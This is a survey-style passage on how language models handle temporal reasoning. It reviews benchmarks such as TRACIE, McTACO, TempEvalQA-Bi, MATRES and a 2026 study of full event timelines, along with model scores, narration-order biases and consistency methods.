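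The questions in TRACIE involve events that a story implies but doesn't state. Zhou, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Reasoning on Implicit Events from Distant Supervision*, took stories from ROCStories and had people write down such events. In one story, Tom is afraid of getting braces, wears them for a while and feels afterwards that it was worth it. The model has to judge whether Tom starts avoiding certain foods before the braces come off. He does, although the story never mentions food. Swapping "before" and "after" turns a true statement into a false one, so guessing scores 50%. When the researchers answered 100 items themselves, their agreement was 94%.

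TempEvalQA-Bi is based on 294 yes-or-no questions that Llorens, Chambers and colleagues (2015), in *SemEval-2015 Task 5*, wrote about news stories, Wikipedia articles and blog posts. In one text a man called Farkas becomes a general and is then cited, and the question is whether he was cited after becoming a general. The answer is "yes", as it is for 275 of the 294 questions, so a system that always answered "yes" would score 94%. To remove this shortcut, Qiu and colleagues (2023) kept the questions with "before" or "after" and paired each with a reversed version, such as whether Farkas was cited before becoming a general. TempEvalQA-Bi has 224 of these pairs, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly.

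### GPT-4 against people and small models

Qiu and colleagues tested OpenAI's models and Meta's LLaMA family on McTACO, CaTeRS and TempEvalQA-Bi, and GPT-4 performed best. The table compares it with people and with small models trained for these tasks.

| | People | Small trained model | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McTACO, every candidate right (%) | 75.8 | 43.6 | 28.5 | 50.2 |
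| McTACO, F1 | 87.1 | 72.3 | 35.9 | 65.3 |
| CaTeRS, pairs in order (%) | – | 77.1 | – | 60.5 |
| TempEvalQA-Bi, both right (%) | – | – | 64.3 | 67.4 |

GPT-4 scored well below the human expert on McTACO. When given examples, it scored higher than RoBERTa, a smaller model, on the strict measure but lower on F1. It did worst on questions about how long events last and when they usually happen, getting only about 40% of them right.

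Lin, Chambers and Durrett (2020) introduced TemporalBART, the small model that beat GPT-4 at sorting events, in *Conditional Generation of Temporally-ordered Event Sequences*. They collected chains of events from novels whose narration order probably matched the order of the events. They then shuffled each chain, deleted some events, and trained BART, a pretrained model from Facebook, to restore the original. TemporalBART was not trained on any CaTeRS stories, so its score reflects general knowledge of which events tend to follow which. GPT-4 had no comparable training and also had to pick the events out of the text in the required format, so part of the 17-point gap may have little to do with time.

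### Asking the same thing twice

Paired questions give more information than a single accuracy figure. A model can get both right, get both wrong, or contradict itself by answering "yes" to both or "no" to both. Someone guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time, get both wrong a quarter of the time, and contradict themselves half the time. Here are the models' results without solved examples, alongside those of some simple strategies.

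| Share of pairs (%) | Both right | Contradictory | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Always "yes" | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 6.6 | 92.4 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA 2 70B, chat version | 38.5 | 58.0 | 3.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 27.7 | 69.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 64.3 | 31.3 | 4.5 |
| Each answer right 80% of the time, independently | 64 | 32 | 4 |

LLaMA 2 did much worse than random guessing because it gave the same answer to both questions in nearly every pair. This bias towards one word is weak evidence about the model's knowledge of the events. The chat version, which was further trained on conversations, gave contradictory answers much less often.

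GPT-4 got about 80% of the single questions right (both questions in 64.3% of pairs, plus one of the two in 31.3%). If its mistakes on the two halves of a pair were independent, it would get both right in 64% of pairs, contradict itself in 32% and be consistently wrong in 4%, which almost exactly matches its results. A reader who had settled on an order for the events, rightly or wrongly, would never contradict himself, and at 80% accuracy would be consistently wrong on 20% of pairs. GPT-4 was consistently wrong on only 10 of 224 pairs, so it seldom stuck to a mistaken order, and its errors look like those of a system that works out each question separately.

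Some pairs must be harder than others, which should push the share of consistently wrong pairs above 4%. GPT-4 therefore probably also tended to repeat the same answer when it was unsure. Giving it solved examples reduced its contradictions only to 27.2%, and having it reason step by step helped little more. Nobody seems to have measured how often people contradict themselves on these pairs.

### Where a model could learn about time

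Qiu and colleagues blame the training data. They took 3,333 pairs of events that annotators had marked as "before" or "after" and checked which event came first in the text. Narration order matched the real order in 1,866 pairs, or 56%. The Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether models prefer text that follows the order of events. They wrote two versions of 100 items from CaTeRS, such as "Mary was very stressed about the job, but she got it" and "Mary got the job. She was very stressed about it." After an adjustment for length, the models gave the version in time order a slightly higher probability on average. They showed no preference when the sentences contained "before" or "after". Instruction tuning doesn't fill the gap either, since only two of the 756 tasks in a large public collection used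 for it are about time. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a proper grasp of time "cannot emerge" from the way developers train language models.

That claim goes further than the evidence, because the 3,333 pairs come from news articles, which often begin with the latest development. In the personal narratives that Sakhawat and colleagues studied, the text follows the order of events in 76% of the pairs with a clear order, and novels are probably more like these narratives than like news. A model trained on all kinds of text therefore gets a better signal of event order than 56% suggests.

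Text also conveys information about time in ways other than narration order. Zhou, Richardson and colleagues searched Wikipedia for sentences in which "before" or "after" links two events, and found 2.8 million. They found another 700,000 pairs in paragraphs that give dates or times for both events, which also show how far apart the events were. For example, if someone goes to the park on 1 January and reviews the trip on the 10th, the review came days later. T5 got 67.9% on TRACIE after fine-tuning on a small set of items, and 76.6% when the researchers first trained it on these pairs. T5 had evidently missed a good deal of this information in ordinary pretraining.

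They raised the score to 78.9% by splitting up questions about when an event ends, which writers rarely mention. The program uses a simple rule:

event 1 ends before event 2 starts if duration₁ < start₂ − start₁

One model estimates how long the first event lasts, another estimates the time between the starts of the two events, and the program compares the two estimates. In a story about a car accident, Farrah is distracted and looks away. A distraction is short, so it probably ends before the next event begins.

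The training data alone also can't explain the contradictions. A model that had learned nothing about the order of events, only that "before" and "after" exclude each other, would guess wrong half the time but never contradict itself.

### Expectations and narration order

In *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether models go by the text or by what usually happens when the two conflict. For example, people are usually sick before they see a doctor, but in "I went to see the doctor. However, I was more seriously sick", the sickness comes after the visit.

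They looked for patterns in the training part of MATRES, a dataset of event pairs from news text with the labels "before", "after", "equal" and "vague". For each pattern they calculated a bias score, the share of its occurrences that have a given label:

b(pattern, r) = count(pattern with label r) ÷ count(pattern with any label)

In TORQUE, another question set, killing comes before arresting with a score of 0.69. A test item counts as a conflict if its right answer is clearly rarer for its pattern than in the data as a whole. Besides the usual order of two events, Fang and colleagues looked at three other kinds of pattern:

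- Narration order, with the expectation that the event mentioned first happened first.
- Tense. A past-tense verb usually describes an earlier event than a present-tense one.
- Grammatical links between the two verbs. What people say has usually happened already, so "Castro said Gonzalez would travel" is a conflict.

The table shows micro-F1, which pools all the answers and is close to plain accuracy.

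| Agrees with the pattern / conflicts with it | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | text-davinci-003, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Usual order of the two events | 75.7 / 59.7 | 56.8 / 54.7 |
| Narration order | 76.8 / 59.2 | 85.8 / 2.6 |
| Tense | 72.8 / 54.8 | 60.3 / 36.7 |
| Grammatical link | 70.0 / 58.5 | 57.7 / 28.6 |

Stored knowledge about events hardly affected text-davinci-003, although the paper's title suggests that it is the main problem. It accounted for a drop of only two points, compared with 83 points for narration order. The model seems to have answered "before" almost every time, whatever the text. In half of the MATRES pairs that Fang and colleagues counted, the event mentioned first also happened first, so a program that always followed narration order would score about 50. The model scored 53.3 on the whole test.

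This is hard to reconcile with Qiu and colleagues' explanation. They found that narration order and event order are only weakly linked in news text, and that the models have only a mild preference for chronological text. Yet text-davinci-003 relied on narration order almost completely, despite the weak evidence for this shortcut in its training data.

Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT on Sentence Level Relations*, found the same bias towards "before" in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model scored at most 47.9 on MATRES, against 77.2 for a fine-tuned BERT, but chose the right cause or effect in about 95% of COPA questions. The two tests differ too much in format to compare directly, but a good score on causes did not guarantee a good score on order. When Fang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on conflicts with narration order, it scored 37.6, which was far better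 than text-davinci-003 but still poor.

### Attempts to repair the errors

Fang and colleagues tried to counter the biases with examples that go against them. The model first answers how two events are related, then writes short passages in which the same events stand in the other possible relations, and finally answers again with those passages in the prompt. For instance, if it first answers that telling came before offering, it writes a story in which someone offers a friend a ride and the friend then tells them she has other plans.

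The gains were modest. On conflicts with narration order, text-davinci-003 rose from 2.6 to 16.6, but its overall score fell from 53.3 to 51.3. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 39.8 to 49.3 overall but did not improve on the narration-order conflicts. The method also depends on how well the model writes. When the researchers checked ten of the passages text-davinci-003 wrote for TORQUE, four were incomplete or lacked the right events.

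In *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, Kim and Hwang (2025) addressed the contradictions directly with a three-step method.

1. The model writes altered versions of the question. "After" becomes "before", for instance, or "1 year" becomes "centuries".
2. It answers the altered questions.
3. It sees the original question together with the altered ones and its answers to them, and decides on a final answer.

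If the model has answered that a couple married both before and after moving to Maine, it now receives both answers and has to choose between them. The results below are for Llama 3 8B with three solved examples. The number after the slash is the share of question groups (pairs, or all the candidates for one McTACO question) with at least one wrong answer, which Kim and Hwang call inconsistency.

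| Accuracy / inconsistency (%) | Plain answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempEvalQA-Bi | 65.4 / 57.6 | 69.6 / 50.0 | 75.9 / 32.7 |
| TRACIE | 57.4 / 75.2 | 63.0 / 56.0 | 68.8 / 39.8 |
| McTACO | 77.7 / 59.8 | 77.6 / 63.4 | 78.7 / 57.7 |

The method made the model's answers more consistent with each other. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but accuracy on the two sets about order also rose by more than ten points. The method did better than taking a majority vote over several answers or having copies of the model debate. Reversing the answer to the altered question did worse than the full method, so the final step of weighing the answers together is useful.

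By Kim and Hwang's definition, a small open model now answers both questions correctly in 67.3% of TempEvalQA-Bi pairs, matching GPT-4's 2023 result with examples. That comparison is shaky because Qiu and colleagues counted a pair as inconsistent only when the model gave the same answer to both questions. If Kim and Hwang's figure for this set follows that rule, the small model would have answered both correctly in about 60% of pairs.

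The method hardly improved performance on McTACO. Changing "1 year" to "centuries" doesn't give the model a strict opposite, because both answers can be wrong. The model also has to know how long things last, which it can't learn by comparing its own answers. The method helped little with questions that involve explicit years, and Kim and Hwang attribute this to the arithmetic.

### Newer models

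Few published results cover the models of 2025 and 2026. Cacioli, Cagliero and Tarasconi (2026), in *Exploring In-Context Learning Strategies for Temporal Ordering of Legal Events*, tested nine models released since April 2025 on LexTime, a set of true and false statements about the order of events in US labour lawsuits, including events that are only implied. Grok 4 did best with 85.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reached 84.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored at most 81.3%. GPT-4 had scored 80.8% in an earlier study.

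Judging by the published scores, about half the statements are true, so guessing would get about 50%. After the same adjustment for guessing as with COPA, GPT-4 scores 62% and Grok 4 scores 71%, a small gain for more than two years of progress.

Longer reasoning made little difference on these statements. GPT-5.2 got 78.6% with low effort, 81.3% with medium and 78.6% with high, and Grok 4 gained about one point between low and high. But extended reasoning helped a great deal in Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2026), *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, which tested models including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ordering historical events they already knew about. The models' accuracy fell quickly as the tasks became more complex. Sorting many known events takes many small comparisons, which a model can make one at a time. With a single statement about a lawsuit, the difficulty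 is probably in interpreting the text, and more steps don't help much with that.

On LexTime, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 mostly erred by rejecting true statements. In its best run, Grok 4 accepted 79% of the true statements and about 8% of the false ones, and GPT-5.2's results were similar. Mistral's Devstral 2, without solved examples, accepted 92% of the true statements but also nearly half of the false ones. As with causal links, some models lean toward accepting statements and others toward rejecting them. The stronger models may be treating an order that the text only implies as unproven, though Cacioli and colleagues did not test this.

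It is unclear how much models have closed the gap with people. On McTACO's strict score, BERT was 33 points behind the expert in 2019 and GPT-4 was 26 behind in 2023. On TRACIE, the best system in 2020 was 15 points below the researchers' own 94%, and Llama 3 8B with Kim and Hwang's method was 25 below. The strongest models of 2026 would very likely do better, but there appear to be no published scores comparing them with people on the four sets, and LexTime has no human score. High scores on the older sets would also be hard to interpret, because models may have seen the questions in training. CaTeRS has been public for ten years and McTACO for seven, and Qiu and colleagues could not rule out such contamination even for GPT-4. Models still make many errors on harder tests with newer texts. When Sakhawat and colleagues had five models sort event pairs into thirteen relations, the best got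 45% right, less than a program that always answers "before".

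## Reconstructing a whole timeline

Someone who has followed Omar's story can place all its events on a single timeline, from the loaf going into the oven to the loaf coming out. A model that orders single pairs of events correctly may still lack such a timeline. GPT-4's contradictory answers to the paired questions in TempEvalQA-Bi suggest that it sometimes worked out each answer separately. A stricter test is to ask a model how every event in a text relates to every other, and check whether its answers are consistent.

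### Thirteen relations and how they combine

The scheme behind most of this research comes from Allen (1983), in *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals*. He treated every event as an interval with a start and an end, because even an event that seems instantaneous, such as finding a letter, turns out to have parts. He also wanted a scheme that works without dates, since English mostly conveys time through tense and by relating one event to another. Two intervals can lie in thirteen ways:

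| X to Y | Reverse | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | after | X ends, and Y starts later | Omar put the loaf in before the post came |
| meets | met by | X ends exactly when Y starts | His nap meets his time awake |
| overlaps | overlapped by | X starts first and ends partway through Y | His nap overlaps the ringing of the alarm |
| during | contains | X starts after Y does and ends before it | The post came during his nap |
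| starts | started by | They start together, and X ends first | The first beep starts the ringing |
| finishes | finished by | They end together, and X starts later | The last beep finishes the ringing |
| equals | equals | They start and end together | The baking equals the loaf's time in the oven |

Two relations are often enough to infer a third, which researchers call composition. If A is before B and B is before C, then A is before C. If the post came during the nap and the nap was before the opening of the window, the post came before the opening of the window. Sometimes composition leaves several possibilities. If A overlaps B and B overlaps C, then A may be before C, meet it or overlap it. If A and C are both before B, any relation between A and C is possible. Sakhawat and colleagues worked through all 169 combinations of two relations and found that 97 leave only one possibility.

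Answers that look reasonable one at a time can form an impossible timeline when composed. Suppose a model puts the nap before the alarm, the alarm before the opening of the window, and the opening of the window before the nap. No order of the three events fits all three answers. A text with 17 events has 136 pairs, so a model that judges each pair separately has many chances to contradict itself.

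A set of answers is satisfiable if at least one arrangement of intervals fits all of them. Checking every group of three events isn't always enough. Allen gives an example, which he credits to Henry Kautz, of four intervals where every three fit together but all four do not. That happens when some pairs still have more than one possible relation, such as "finishes or is finished by". If every pair has exactly one relation, a program can turn each relation into comparisons between starts and ends. The timeline is possible if no chain of "earlier than" comparisons leads back to where it started.

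### How annotators filled in the timeline

People also find it hard to produce complete timelines. TimeBank, released in 2003, has 183 news articles with 6,418 labelled relations among 7,935 events and 1,414 time expressions. Its annotators labelled only the relations they thought important. According to *Dense Temporal Annotation on a Timeline* (2019), these make up between 1% and 5% of all possible links.

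Cassidy, McDowell and colleagues (2014), in *An Annotation Framework for Dense Event Ordering*, point out that when a pair of events or dates has no label, the annotator either found no clear order or never looked at the pair. In one TimeBank sentence, police confirm on Friday the identity of a body found by a highway. The sentence has three events and one date, which make six pairs. All six have a clear order, but TimeBank labels only three.

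TimeBank-Dense covers 36 TimeBank articles. Annotators labelled the relation between every pair of events or dates in the same or neighbouring sentences, and between each event or date and the date of the article. The annotation software required a label for every pair. It also filled in any label that followed from earlier ones by composition (if A is before B and B is before C, then A is before C), and annotators could not override it. The dataset has 12,715 relations, about twice as many as the whole of TimeBank. Annotators could choose one of five definite labels or "vague", and 46% of the relations were labelled vague.

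The annotators agreed on 65.1% of the labels, and most disagreements were about whether a pair was vague. For TimeBank, Cassidy and colleagues report 71% agreement, but Alsayyahi and Batista-Navarro (2023), in *TIMELINE*, put it at around 55% and blame the lack of rules about which events to pair. The 71% figure probably measures only how often annotators chose the same label for pairs they had both marked.

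Ning, Wu and Roth (2018), in *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations*, traced much of the disagreement between annotators to pairs of events with no real order. In one article, Serbian police try to restore order and 51 people die in clashes. If the police never succeeded, one can argue that restoring order came before the deaths or after them. Their dataset, MATRES, puts intentions, opinions and hypothetical events on separate time axes and compares only events on the same axis.

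MATRES compares only the starts of events because people judge the start of an event much more easily than its end. Among crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test, 67% of answers about starts matched the experts' answers, compared with 37% of answers about ends. Only 11% of applicants passed the test for ends. Annotators answer two questions, whether A could have started before B and whether B could have started before A. If both answers are yes, the pair is labeled "vague", and if both are no, it is labeled "equal".

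These changes raised agreement between experts to a kappa of 0.84, from the 0.60s in earlier work. They also removed much of the vagueness, as 608 of 800 pairs that are vague in TimeBank-Dense have a definite label in MATRES. However, its labels do not distinguish an event that happened during another from one that happened after it. The post came during Omar's nap and he opened the window after the nap, but both events started later than the nap, so both get the label "after".

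MATRES keeps TimeBank-Dense's restriction to events in neighbouring sentences. *Beyond Pairwise* (Eirew, Bar and Dagan, 2025) removed this restriction in a new dataset, OmniTemp, in which students labelled every pair among 15 to 18 main events in each of 30 news summaries. When GPT-4o was asked about one pair at a time, its answers contained an average of 29 contradictions per summary. Asking for all the relations at once reduced this to 10, and having the model first describe the timeline in ordinary words reduced it to 7. Accuracy did not improve as consistently, with an F1 of 67.2 for separate questions, 62.3 for everything at once and 68.5 with the description first.

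### Every pair in 360 narratives

In October 2026, Sakhawat and colleagues combined the two hardest requirements, covering all thirteen relations and every pair of events. They wrote the 360 passages themselves, so the passages can't have been in the models' training data. A typical passage has 241 words and 17 events, the largest has 78 events, and there are 101,880 pairs in total. Only 22 passages mention a year or a day of the month. In the rest, a model has to place events in time using phrases such as "twelve days later" or verb forms such as "had been shortlisted", which marks an earlier event.

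Each model received a passage, a numbered list of its events and a definition of each relation. It had to write a matrix with one row and one column for each event, and a symbol in each cell showing how the row's event relates to the column's. Each pair of events appears twice, so if one cell contains "before", its mirror image should contain "after". The researchers scored one half of the matrix against their own labels and used the other half to check whether the model's answers were consistent.

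The researchers fixed the prompt, the reference labels, the scoring rules and seven predictions before querying any model. This prevents them from picking whichever score suits their conclusion after seeing the results. No outside body recorded the date, so readers have to trust that the researchers made these choices first.

Choosing macro-F1 in advance as the main measure matters because a program that always answers "before" is right for 60.7% of the scored pairs. Its precision for that label is 0.607 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.607 ÷ 1.607, or about 0.755. Its F1 for each of the other twelve labels is zero, so its macro-F1 is only 0.058.

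| | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | Pairs with a usable answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.2 | 0.270 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.0 | 0.215 | 48.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 32.8 | 0.128 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 20.2 | 0.119 | 34.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.1 | 0.003 | 2.4 |
| Always "before" | 60.7 | 0.058 | 100 |

Four of the five models have a higher macro-F1 than the program that always answers "before", but none has a higher accuracy. DeepSeek's macro-F1 of 0.270 is more than four times the program's but still low. The last column suggests that much of the difficulty has little to do with time.

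### Rows with one symbol too many

The scoring program discarded any row with the wrong number of symbols, because it couldn't tell which column each symbol belonged to. Most of DeepSeek's malformed rows (77.5%) were off by exactly one symbol. On passages with 8 to 15 events, DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini each gave usable answers for at least 96.8% of pairs. On passages with more than 40 events, DeepSeek gave usable answers for 33.6% of pairs and GPT-6-Luna for 9.9%, and 30% of DeepSeek's replies hit the limit on output length. Only 33 passages were that long, but they contain 39.5% of all pairs because the number of pairs grows so quickly with the number of events.

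Sakhawat and colleagues then wrote a second program to recover answers from the malformed rows. If a row has 18 symbols instead of 17, for example, the program aligns it once from the left end and once from the right. It accepts an answer wherever both alignments put the same symbol in a column, because the answer is then the same no matter which symbol was extra. It fills some of the remaining gaps from the mirror cells.

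This raised DeepSeek's share of usable answers from 60.0% to 83.6%, and its accuracy to about 63%. That is 2.3 points above always answering "before", but the confidence interval runs from 4.1 points below to 8.6 above, so the two are statistically indistinguishable. Its macro-F1 rose only from 0.270 to 0.301. The newly usable answers come largely from runs of identical symbols, and "before" is the most common symbol, which may be why accuracy rose so much more than macro-F1. The researchers devised this program after seeing the results and kept the original scores as their main ones.

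The models can be compared more fairly on the 22,665 pairs that all of them except Mistral answered. DeepSeek got 80.5% of these right and GPT-6-Luna 78.6%. Gemini got 61.4%, about the same as the 61.5% from always answering "before" regardless of the text. These pairs come disproportionately from short passages, so the scores are weak evidence about long ones. DeepSeek's macro-F1 was still only 0.438 because it missed most of the rare relations.

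### Overlaps and flashbacks

DeepSeek's F1 was 0.65 for "before", 0.56 for "after" and about 0.4 for "during" and "contains". No model scored above 0.07 for "overlaps" or "overlapped by". An Allen relation fixes four comparisons between the starts and ends of two events, and 83.6% of DeepSeek's wrong answers for overlaps differed from the reference in only one of them. A model that answers "before" when the reference is "overlaps", for example, is wrong only about whether the first event was still going on when the second began.

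Stories seldom state when events end, and the crowd workers for MATRES also did badly at judging end times. Some of the reference labels for overlaps may therefore be matters of opinion. Sakhawat and colleagues have not measured how well independent annotators would agree with these labels, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. The two overlap relations make up only 2.5% of the pairs, but they are two of the thirteen relations that macro-F1 averages, so failing on both lowers the score a good deal.

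Flashbacks were the other clear weakness. The prompt's list of events usually follows the order of the story, so both the text and the list can mislead a model about when a flashback happened. The researchers separated the two cues by using the pairs where only one was misleading. DeepSeek got 91–92% of its answers right whether one or both cues matched the real order. When neither did, it got 73.9%, and GPT-6-Luna got 71.1%. Gemini's accuracy fell to 37.5% or lower whenever the list was out of order, regardless of the order in the story, so it seems to have relied on the list.

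The stronger models depend far less on narration order than text-davinci-003, which in 2023 almost always failed when the text reversed the order of events. They could use either cue to correct for the other, and they were usually right even when both cues were misleading. Researchers deliberately build the same kind of reversal into tests of causal reasoning.

### Consistent timelines can still be wrong

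The mirror cells and the loop test show how consistent each model's answers are with one another. The table lists this consistency alongside the accuracy of the answers each model gave. The middle column covers only passages where the model answered every scored pair.

| | Pairs whose two answers clash (%) | Complete timelines that are possible | Usable answers that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
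| DeepSeek | 0.3 | 212 of 242 | 75.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.4 | 138 of 222 | 72.8 |
| Gemini | 21.3 | 68 of 207 | 56.9 |
| Qwen | 37.6 | 19 of 114 | 58.5 |

GPT-6-Luna's answers contradicted each other about twenty times as often as DeepSeek's but were nearly as accurate. Qwen's answers had the most contradictions and were slightly more accurate than Gemini's, although the two models answered different sets of pairs. DeepSeek's answers hardly ever contradicted each other, but a quarter of them were wrong.

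A consistent timeline can be wrong. A reader who assumes that the events in Omar's story happened in the order they are told will think that he took the loaf out, then put it in, then slept, and no two of those beliefs conflict. Mirror cells are also easy to make consistent, because the model writes both halves of the matrix in one reply and can copy one half from the other with the symbols reversed.

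Sakhawat and colleagues also tried to repair the timelines with a solver, which looked for the possible timeline that kept the most of the model's answers. This raised accuracy by 5.8 to 13.9 points, but nearly all of the gain came from pairs the model had left blank, which the solver had to fill. On the pairs DeepSeek had already answered, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Filling every blank with "before" worked better than the solver for all four models. DeepSeek's accuracy rose to 59.1% with the solver and 70.2% with "before".

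A solver can detect that three answers conflict but not which one is wrong, so it does better with some measure of the model's confidence. Eirew and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on each document and had their solver weight each label by how often it came up. This gave an F1 of 74.5 on OmniTemp, against 72.4 for a simple majority vote, and 63.0 against 58.0 on MATRES. The best trained system they tested scored higher, with 80.7 on OmniTemp and 80.6 on MATRES.

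Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come from misreading the relations in the text, not from lacking the logic to combine them. In the average passage, 88.7% of the reference relations follow by composition from two others. If the models couldn't combine relations, they would often have both of the relations they needed and still get the third wrong. This happened in at most 4.4% of the errors on events two or more sentences apart. The models had both relations for 66–78% of the pairs they got right. The pattern fits a model that misplaces an event, which disrupts its relations to many other events at once.

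### How far to trust the reference

The same people wrote the passages, chose the events and labelled them, and their labels also contradict each other in 32 of the 360 reference timelines. All 640 contradictions have the same form: A meets B, B meets C, and A meets C. If A ends when B starts and B takes any time, A must be before C, so a model that gives the logically correct answer, "before", loses a point.

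The errors seem to mostly involve "meets". On 665 pairs, at least four of the five models gave the same answer and disagreed with the reference, most often by answering "before" where the reference has "meets". Merging "meets" with "before" raised DeepSeek's macro-F1 from 0.270 to 0.283 and did not change the ranking of the models. Leaving out the 32 faulty passages gave DeepSeek a macro-F1 of 0.290. These flaws therefore can't explain the low scores, though an independent annotator might find others that the logic doesn't expose.

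The choice of models is a bigger limit on how well the results generalize to other language models. Small, low-cost models were prominent among the five, and the entire experiment cost $8.84. Each model got one prompt and one attempt, with reasoning effort set to medium where the model offered that setting. Asking for one row at a time might have prevented many of the malformed rows. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher, but these results can't show by how much.

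### When the text gives the dates

Other tests involve much less reading. *ChronoSense* (Islakoglu and Kalo, 2025) gives models two historical events with their start and end years, then tests them with true-or-false questions about how the events are related in time. In one item, the model is given the dates of the fourth cholera pandemic (1863 to 1875) and World War II (1939 to 1945) and must judge whether the pandemic came before the war without any overlap. The test covers all thirteen relations, and half of the statements are true, so guessing gets 50%.

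GPT-4o judged 87% of the statements correctly without solved examples and 95% with three. It was right about "overlaps" 88.4% of the time and did worst on "equals", with 69%. Most of the six smaller models scored between 50% and 75%, or failed to answer "true" or "false". GPT-4o's score on "overlaps" suggests that recognising an overlap is not very difficult once the model knows when both events started and ended. These results are only loosely comparable with those from the 2026 narratives, because the models are different and accepting or rejecting one statement is easier than choosing among thirteen relations.

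When Islakoglu and Kalo replaced the names of the events with "Event A" and "Event B", GPT-4o's score fell from 87% to 78%. They suspect that models rely partly on memory of the events. The prompt still gave the years, so a model that only compared numbers should not have needed the names. But plain labels may also be easier to mix up, which would lower the score even if memory played no part.

*QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tested 33 models on 195 questions about Allen's relations themselves, without any events. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort got 192 or 193 right in each of three runs, and 22 of the models could name the reverse of every relation. This supports the conclusion that strong models know the logic, though GPT-5.2 was not among the five models in the narrative study, and only one of those came from the same company.

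A separate line of work trains small models for the task. Most researchers have simplified it to a few relations, but Sousa, Campos and Jorge (2026), in *Looking for the Bottleneck in Fine-grained Temporal Relation Classification*, went back to the full set. They fine-tuned models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on TempEval-3, a collection of 275 news articles with detailed labels. Their system compares the starts and ends of the two events, and then works out the most probable relation from the four results. The probability that X "starts" Y, for example, is

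P(starts together) × P(X starts before Y ends) × P(X ends after Y starts) × P(X ends before Y ends)

The best version scored 70.1% on temporal awareness, the highest score so far on that test. Temporal awareness is a form of F1 that accounts for relations implied by others. But the system predicted only "before", "after", "simultaneous", "includes" and "is included". Relations such as "starts" and "finishes" require one pair of endpoints to coincide while another does not, and the model seldom assigned high confidence to two endpoints coinciding. Its training data contained few examples of this: the original data had only 51 cases where the end of one event coincided with the start of the other, as in "meets", and more than 9,000 where one came earlier.

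Sousa and colleagues found no other open dataset with labels detailed enough for their method and a full set of test answers. TempEval-3 follows guidelines that have no label for overlaps, so a system could score 100% on it without recognising one.

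## Texts written to set order against cause

In ordinary passages, narration order and a model's stored knowledge often suggest the right answer, so a model that relied on these clues could score about as well as one that follows the story. To tell the two apart, researchers write texts in which one of the clues suggests the wrong answer.

### Stories told backwards

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) started from chains of events whose causes they had fixed in advance. In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. A language model then wrote one sentence for each link, either in the order of the chain or in reverse. The reversed story opens with the fundraiser, made possible by the generous patrons the wine tasting had attracted, and then says that the exhibition led to the wine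 tasting.

They made about 2,500 such stories, each with a chain of 4 to 20 events. They picked the events at random from long lists, so knowing what usually causes what is little help. Each sentence states its causal link outright, with phrases like "because of", so a reader only has to join the links together.

The question was always whether one event caused another, directly or indirectly. They put it to the models in five ways:

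- asking it directly
- asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer
- putting a few solved examples in the prompt
- having the model arrange all the events into a causal graph (here simply a list in causal order), and letting a program read the answer off the list
- giving the model its own list together with the story, and then asking the question

With the first three methods, GPT-4o did very well on forward stories, but on backward stories its accuracy was much lower and fell further as the chains got longer. The model often picked the event mentioned earlier as the cause. Reading the answers off the list was about 50% better than the other methods on backward stories. It worked as well there as on forward stories and stayed accurate in long chains.

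GPT-4o could put the events of a backward story in the right order, but when asked about two of them, it often contradicted its own list. In the fifth method, the prompt contained the list and a note that each event on it causes all the later ones, but GPT-4o made the same mistakes again when the prompt also included the story. Yamin and colleagues suspect that building the list forces the model to work through the whole story, and that seeing the story again lets it fall back on the shortcut. That fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

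Their first set of solved examples may have been poor, since the answer to all three was "yes". The conference version of the paper, *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (2026), used four examples, two of them with the answer "no", but they still didn't help much.

People can follow these stories. For the conference version, three graduate students from outside the team read 150 of them and 300 stories of two other kinds, with two students reading each story. Given the names of the events, both students rebuilt the exact chain for 97–98% of the stories. But GPT-4o also does well on this list task, and the students did not answer the direct questions, so we don't know how often people would get those wrong.

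Yamin and colleagues also repeated the test with newer models. Llama 3.1 70B had the same trouble with backward stories, but GPT-5 Thinking, set to high reasoning effort, did about as well on them as on forward ones. It made some mistakes on forward stories, where many of the older models were perfect. Yamin and colleagues took these mistakes as a sign that the model was reasoning instead of using a shortcut. GPT-5 Thinking's similar performance on forward and backward stories is much better evidence for that than the mistakes, which could have many other causes.

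The shortcut can also arise outside stories and prompting. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) describes experiments that produced it by training models on sentences about invented events.

### Stories that contradict common knowledge

The second clue is stored knowledge. To test it, Yamin and colleagues asked a model for pairs of events in which the first would normally prevent the second or bring about its opposite, then built chains in which the first does lead to the second. In one story, a woman's stressful job leads to a lack of sleep, which makes her oddly euphoric, and her happiness improves her thinking. The stressful job therefore leads to increased happiness in this story, though anyone answering from general knowledge would say it doesn't. They told all these stories in chronological order so that narration order couldn't affect the results.

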